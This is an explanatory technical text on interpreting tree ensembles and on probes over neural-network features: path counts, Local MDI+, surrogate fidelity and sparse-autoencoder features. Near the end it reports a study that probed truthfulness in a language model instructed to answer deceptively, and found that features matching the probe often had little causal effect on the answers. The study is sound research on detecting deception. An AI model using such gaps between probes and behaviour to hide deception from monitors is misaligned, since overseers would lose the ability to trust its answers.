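*Local MDI+* starts from the fact that a tree's predictions are the same as those of a linear regression with one variable per split. The variable for split $s$ is

$$\psi_s(x) = \begin{cases} \sqrt{N_R/N_L} & \text{if } x \text{ goes left,}\\ -\sqrt{N_L/N_R} & \text{if } x \text{ goes right,}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ does not reach } s,\end{cases}$$

where $N_L$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of training examples in the two branches. If 20 examples go left and 80 go right, $\psi_s$ is 2 on the left and −0.5 on the right. The method adds the feature's own value $x_j$ as another variable. It then refits the regression with a penalty on large coefficients, using the examples that the tree didn't train on as well as those that it did. The score for one tree is

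$$\text{LMDI+}_j(x) = \sum_{s \text{ on } j} \hat\beta_s\,\psi_s(x) + \hat\beta_j\,x_j,$$

and the forest's score is the average over its trees.

Without the penalty, the held-out examples and the extra variable, $\hat\beta_s\,\psi_s(x)$ equals the change in the average outcome at split $s$, so the score reduces to the path contribution. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of splits that reflect noise, whereas a count would include those splits at full weight. The extra variable captures smooth effects that a tree can only approximate in steps. It also allows a feature to get a score without being on the input's path, as long as the tree uses it somewhere. However, the scores describe the refitted regression, whose predictions can differ from those of the forest.

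### Where two paths part

People often want to know why they got a different result from someone else. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, answers this for boosted trees by comparing two inputs tree by tree. Trees in which both inputs reach the same leaf add nothing to the gap between their scores. In every other tree, the whole difference goes to the feature at the split where the two paths part:

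$$\hat{y}(z) - \hat{y}(x) = \sum_j\ \sum_{b \,:\, \text{paths part on } j} \big(f_b(z) - f_b(x)\big),$$

where $f_b$ is the score from tree $b$. The sum is exact, and across 2,060 cases it matched the model's own gap up to rounding error.

Luzio compares a rejected credit applicant with an accepted one and reports the number of trees alongside the contributions. The last column shows how much the score changes if only that feature takes the accepted applicant's value:

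| Feature | Trees | Contribution | Changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving credit in use | 75 | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Months since oldest account | 16 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Average age of accounts | 14 | 0.182 | 0.291 |
| Instalment debt burden | 11 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |

The count ranks the main factor first but understates its effect. This factor appears on decision paths in 64 per cent of the trees but accounts for 83 per cent of the gap. The count also ranks the instalment debt burden well above the number of instalment loans, although the number of loans contributes slightly more.

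The contributions still depend on the order of the tests. A message that has a link but no "free" and comes from a known sender gets no votes for spam. Its paths separate from the example message's at F in trees 1 and 3 and at K in tree 2, so F gets 2/3 of the gap between the two messages and K gets 1/3. Changing either feature alone would remove just one of the example message's votes for spam. Tree 3 switches to "not spam" only if both change, but F gets that tree's whole contribution because the tree tests it first. The same effect could explain why changing revolving credit alone closes less than half of the gap attributed to it.

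### Tests with known signals

Simulations can show whether a measure finds the features that generated the data. Loecher simulated 1,000 examples with 50 features, in which the first feature had two distinct values, the second had three, and so on. Five of the first ten features affected the outcome. The score is the probability that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance:

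| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Gain | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.66 |
| TreeSHAP, held-out examples only | 0.73 |
| Gain with a held-out correction | 0.92 |

Gain did far worse than chance because it is biased toward features with many possible thresholds, and the relevant features had few values and therefore few thresholds. TreeSHAP reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

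This experiment did not include counts, but Epifanio tested a path measure on a similar problem. The measure is the average percentage of tests on each case's path that use a given feature. Each of 100 data sets had 120 cases and five features, and only one feature, which took yes/no values, was informative. In forests of conditional inference trees, which choose features without favouring those with many thresholds, the path measure ranked that feature first in 69 per cent of data sets. The next best method, permutation importance in the same kind of forest, did so in 54 per cent. With ordinary trees, the path measure usually ranked the informative feature last, as did gain and minimal depth. The type of tree therefore mattered more than whether the method counted a feature's tests or measured their effect.

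Epifanio's second simulation had twelve features, four of them strongly correlated. When every feature was a candidate at every node, the path measure in conditional inference trees came closest to the true ranking. It gave the four most important features, two of which were in the correlated group, an average rank of about 3, close to the ideal 2.5. It still ranked an irrelevant feature in the correlated group too high, at 6.8 on average instead of 9.5.

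Another simulation tested whether path percentages reflect the individual case. X₂ affected the outcomes only when X₁ was 0. X₂ made up 53 per cent of the tests on the paths of cases with X₁ = 0, but 7 per cent when X₁ was 1. A local count can therefore show that a feature matters for some inputs and not for others, even though it does not measure the size of any test's effect.

*Local MDI+* reports a harder test with 250 examples and 100 features, half of them correlated with one another. Six of the correlated features generated the outcome, and noise made up 90 per cent of its variance. At high correlations, TreeSHAP, local gain and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around each input) ranked independent noise features above those six. Local MDI+ ranked the six highest at every correlation up to 0.99.

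### Tests on real data

When nobody knows the true signals, researchers can remove features and see how well the remaining ones predict. *Local MDI+* reports a test of this kind on twelve data sets. For each training example, the researchers kept the features that a measure ranked highest and replaced the rest with their averages. They then trained a new forest and tested it on complete examples. With the top 10 per cent of features, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 out of four methods, ahead of LIME (2.17), TreeSHAP (2.83) and local gain (3.75). This tests how well a measure finds features that predict the outcome, so a measure could do badly and still correctly describe what the original forest used.

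Epifanio compared the path measure with other ways of choosing features for a new forest. The task was to predict which of 876 sites in plant RNA the plant edits, using 43 features. A conditional inference forest with all the features had an error rate of 28.6 per cent. Keeping only the ten features with the highest path percentages reduced it to 27.9 per cent, and so did keeping the ten with the highest permutation importance.

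Measures with quite different theoretical properties often agree in practice. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared path contributions with Shapley values on 164 classification data sets and found very strong correlations for both random forests and XGBoost. They also retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features, and a subset's total importance predicted the model's loss almost equally well with either measure. Path contributions took orders of magnitude less computation. Sutera and colleagues likewise found average correlations close to 1 between local gain, path contributions and TreeSHAP on two digit-recognition problems.

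The order bias still matters despite these correlations. A forest averages over many trees with different orders, which tends to cancel the bias, but features that usually come late will keep their advantage. The ranking can also be reversed for one person even when the correlation across a data set is high.

### When a count is the better summary

Counts are often more useful for finding which conditions recur together. On the example message's three paths, L+ appears every time, twice with F+ and once with K−. This suggests that a link matters in combination with either of the other two conditions. The Shapley values of 0.403, 0.153 and 0.153 don't show this, because a score that added points for each condition separately could have the same values. With such a score, the word "free" would raise the total for a message without a link, whereas in the filter it has no effect on such a message.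 This is why LocalLSSFind, which looks for rules, counts groups of signed features. Group versions of Shapley values exist, but they measure how far a joint effect differs from the separate effects, not how often the model tests the conditions together.

Counts also work when a forest predicts several outputs at once. Epifanio applied the path measure to a forest that predicted the levels of 21 fats in the livers of 40 mice from diet, genotype and the activity of 120 genes. Path contributions would give each feature 21 numbers per mouse, in different units, whereas the path measure gives one percentage. On average, diet accounted for 34 per cent of the tests and genotype for 20 per cent. Retraining with the top ten features reduced the average standardised error from 54.8 to 45.6, but Epifanio had selected those features using all the mice, so the second figure is probably too low.

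A count can also reveal tests whose effects cancel out. Palczewska and colleagues built a forest of two trees to distinguish two species of iris. For one plant, the trees predicted different species, and every feature had a total contribution of zero. The contributions correctly show that the features had no net effect on the score, but only a record of the tests shows that the trees used the plant's measurements to make those predictions.

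## What a frequent feature shows about a model's reasoning

Suppose a hospital has a forest of 100 trees that predicts which patients will die within a year. For one patient, 95 trees predict death, and in 90 trees the patient's path includes a test for whether a doctor has made a referral to palliative care, which is care for people with serious illnesses. People might use this count to support any of five claims:

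| Claim | Does the count support it? | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trees test referral often | Yes, for this patient and this forest | None |
| Referral is statistically related to death | Partly | A comparison with chance, and new data |
| This prediction would change without the referral | It shows only that it might | A rerun of the forest without the referral |
| Referral causes death | No | An experiment, or a study that rules out other explanations |
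| Another model, which the trees imitate or read from, uses referral | No | A test on the other model |

### From the trees to the world

The claim that the trees often test the referral feature for a patient only restates how often it appears on that patient's decision paths. The claim can still be wrong if the count comes from the whole forest, because referral could have the highest split count in the forest and appear on none of that patient's paths.

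Showing that a feature is statistically related to the outcome takes more evidence than its frequency, because trees also split on noise. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared twelve ways of replacing a forest with a simpler model. One of them selects the tree that most resembles the others in the forest. In a simulation where 8 of 100 features affected the outcome, the selected tree typically used all 92 irrelevant features as well.

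A pattern can also be present in a model but absent from new data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained several kinds of model, including boosted trees, on data from stroke patients. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra query these models and list any unexpected relationships. It described the models accurately, writing formulas that reproduced their outputs with an average R² of 0.976. But only 11 per cent of the 601 relationships it listed held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features. Among the listed relationships that passed a statistical test on the training data, 33 per cent held.

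To find out whether the patient's prediction would change, the hospital can delete the referral from the record and run the forest again. Sometimes the count makes this unnecessary. If a feature is on the path in a share $P$ of the trees, changing that feature alone can change at most that share of the votes. When the winning class has a share $v$ of the votes in a two-class forest, the prediction therefore can't change if

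$$P < v - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The vote for death was 95 out of 100, so no feature on fewer than 45 paths can reverse the prediction by itself. Referral is on 90 paths, so it could reverse the prediction, but it may still be redundant, like the word "free" in the spam filter example.

Doctors refer patients who are already very ill, so a referral predicts death well without causing it, and may even determine the forest's output. Cancelling the referral might change the prediction, but it would not cure the illness. The recovery theorem for threshold rules concerns which features predict the average outcome, so it doesn't establish the effect of changing them. An experiment, such as the gene-silencing tests by Wang and colleagues, could provide evidence of that effect.

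### Why a path is not a reason

Another patient's path might include the test "systolic blood pressure > 162.5", which accurately records a step in the computation. A doctor who gave high blood pressure as a reason for concern could explain why it is dangerous and defend the cut-off, but the tree contains no such justification. The training algorithm chose 162.5 because two patients in the training data had readings of 162 and 163, and splitting the data between those readings decreased impurity the most. Without one of those patients, the threshold might have been different.

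Liu and Yang found many thresholds in their audit that are hard to justify. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to report problems, such as implausible jumps in risk, and checked its reports against the models. Most reports that failed the check described something that was in the model but too small to pass. Nearly all of these were steps in tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15 in log-odds, which changes the odds by about 16 per cent. Many were probably by-products of approximating a smooth curve with thresholds.

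A feature can also stand in for something the data don't record, as referral does for a doctor's judgement of how ill the patient is. *Playing Psychic* (2026) may contain a similar case. It uses random forests to predict whether a reasoning model will solve a coding task, based on features of the model's written reasoning. On one benchmark, the length of the reasoning had the highest importance for both models studied. Length could be a sign of difficulty, since harder tasks may lead to longer reasoning. If so, shortening the reasoning wouldn't correct a wrong answer.

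### Trees that imitate another model

Sometimes the trees themselves explain another model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a surrogate as an interpretable model trained to approximate a "teacher". To build a surrogate tree, one runs the teacher on a set of inputs and trains the tree on its outputs instead of the true classes. A method called TREPAN extracted trees from neural networks as early as 1995. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* stresses that a surrogate represents another model, whereas most scientific models represent something in the world.

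Fidelity measures how often the surrogate $g$ agrees with the teacher $h$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = h(x_i)].$$

*ReasonX* (2026) also uses the fidelity at each leaf, because a surrogate that agrees with the teacher on 95 per cent of all inputs might agree on only 60 per cent of those that reach a particular leaf. The path to that leaf would then be a poor explanation.

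High fidelity doesn't show that the two models use the same features. If the teacher tests only the link column and the surrogate tests only the matching "http" column, fidelity is still 100 per cent.

Accurate models also agree with each other simply because they are accurate. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if their error rates are $e_g$ and $e_h$,

$$\text{fidelity} \ge 1 - e_g - e_h.$$

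In *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model that correctly classified 95.7 per cent of the test emails in the Spambase data. Any other filter that was 95 per cent accurate on those emails would agree with the model on at least 90.7 per cent of them, whatever features it used.

Pensa and colleagues build several small surrogate trees for one XGBoost model:

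1. Calculate the Shapley values of all features for every training example.
2. Group the examples by which features matter most to their predictions.
3. For each group, train a shallow tree on XGBoost's predictions, using only the features that matter most in that group.

To explain a new prediction, the method assigns the input to a group and reports the input's path through that group's tree. If the tree's prediction differs from XGBoost's, the method reports the Shapley values instead.

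The researchers compared this method with two others on 20 data sets. One competitor, XGBTA, approximates the whole XGBoost model with a single tree. The other, MaSDT, groups similar inputs and trains a shallow tree for each group. The table gives the fidelity on test data and, in brackets, the average number of tests on a path:

| Data set | Pensa and colleagues | XGBTA | MaSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
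| Voting records | 100% (1.0) | 100% (2.0) | 100% (0.7) |
| Spambase | 95.4% (3.0) | 94.7% (10.0) | 92.8% (6.6) |
| Adult | 93.9% (3.3) | 96.0% (10.0) | 93.7% (5.0) |
| Heart disease | 62.2% (4.4) | 71.1% (5.0) | 60.0% (1.7) |

Their method had the highest or joint-highest fidelity on 11 data sets. Its fidelity advantage over XGBTA was not statistically significant, but its paths were much shorter. Pensa's *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (2025) extends the approach to random forests and again reports competitive fidelity.

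Surrogates with equal fidelity can have different feature counts. On the voting records, all three surrogates agreed with XGBoost on every test case, but their paths had different average numbers of tests, so their feature counts must differ too. MaSDT's average of 0.7 means that some inputs reached a leaf without any test. For these inputs, every feature has a path count of zero because assigning the input to a group had already determined its class. Pensa and colleagues' paths also leave out the features that determine an input's group.

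Mairhöfer and colleagues measured separately how closely surrogate models matched a forest's predictions and how closely they matched its use of features. In one simulation, the outcome was an exclusive-or of two features, and another 18 features had no direct effect. A method called RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions, but the features it used had little similarity to the forest's. In two other simulations, the tree selected from the forest matched the forest's use of features best and its predictions worst. They conclude that similar predictions alone don't justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's.

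Perfect fidelity over every possible input would be stronger evidence. The link column and the "http" column would fail this test because they differ on some possible inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof that any tree ensemble has an equivalent single tree. The ensemble and the tree respond identically to every change in a feature, but their path counts can still differ, as they did when tree 3 of the spam filter was reordered.

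### Trees that read a neural network's features

A tree can also use the internal state of a neural network as its input. The network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a test on it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $f$ in which most entries are zero:

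$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few entries of $f$ are active. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and people try to interpret it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, recommends in its documentation decision trees trained on a language model's internal features as "highly accurate and interpretable", and uses one to classify financial news as positive or negative. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used boosted trees to detect AI-written text. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-2B, summed each feature's activations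 over the whole text, and trained XGBoost on the totals. They then studied the features XGBoost ranked highest.

If a feature is frequent in such a tree, the network's activations probably contain information that helps the tree. This doesn't mean that the network uses the information for the same task. XGBoost was detecting AI text, not Gemma-2-2B. Kuznetsov and colleagues also strengthened individual features while Gemma was generating text, to see how its style changed. This can show that a feature affects Gemma's writing, but not that Gemma uses it to recognise AI text.

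A feature can predict a model's behaviour even when the model can't be using it. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that features from smaller language models can predict the actions of larger ones. Both models respond to the same text, so the smaller model's features can carry information about whatever influences the larger model.

The order of tests on a decision path is also unlikely to reveal an order of steps in the network. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), logistic regression, which adds up weighted features without testing them in any order, generally did about as well as XGBoost.

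A feature's meaning is also often uncertain. Kuznetsov and colleagues linked one of their best features to needlessly complex writing, but Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, links it to mathematical expressions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that could be mistaken for a sign of reasoning because it is active in step-by-step problem-solving. It is just as active in a description of a sculpture made of a "cube" and a "rectangle", so it responds to vocabulary. A tree that often tests this feature may be detecting technical words.

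### Changing the feature and watching the output

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov did this with VGG16, a network that classifies images, in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2024). They trained a tree to take 8,192 activations from one layer as input and imitate the rest of the network on 16 kinds of image. Each split tests whether a weighted sum of activations is at least zero, with most of the weights set to zero. The tree used 1,366 of the activations and had a test error of 7.9 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for VGG16.

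They then set the other 6,826 activations to zero in the network itself, and its predictions stayed almost the same. A second test used the tree's paths to control the network:

1. Choose a class and follow the path from the root to its leaf.
2. At each split, find the activations whose weights push an image away from this path. Activations in this layer are never negative, so setting these to zero removes everything that could send an image the wrong way.
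3. Make the same changes in VGG16 and run it on all the images.

For most images, VGG16 then predicted the chosen class. Only about 200 activations were critical to each set of changes. These results are good evidence that the network's output depends on the activations along the tree's path, and in the direction the tree implies.

Keeping the tree's 1,366 activations and removing the rest gives weaker evidence that the network normally relies on those activations and not on the others. The others may contain the same information, as correlated features do. To show that the network needs the 1,366, researchers would have to remove them and keep the rest.

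Much of the other evidence comes from probes, which are simple, usually linear models that predict something from a network's activations. They raise the same question as trees do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

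Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, with 12 per cent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones. Features that match a probe are therefore more likely than random ones to affect the output, but many have little effect.

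Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found a wider gap. Features in two small language models predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.72. But when the researchers changed selected features in the question or the answer options, one at a time, they corrected only 0.19 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random features. This small effect doesn't prove that the models don't use these features, because many of them may contribute to the same answer.

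Better features can narrow the gap. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2026) presents a sparse autoencoder designed for text classifiers, and reports that the autoencoder's features have more causal influence than those from standard methods.

What an experiment shows about a model's reasoning also depends on which output the researchers measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced part of a language model's internal state while it was reasoning. This often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the replacement.
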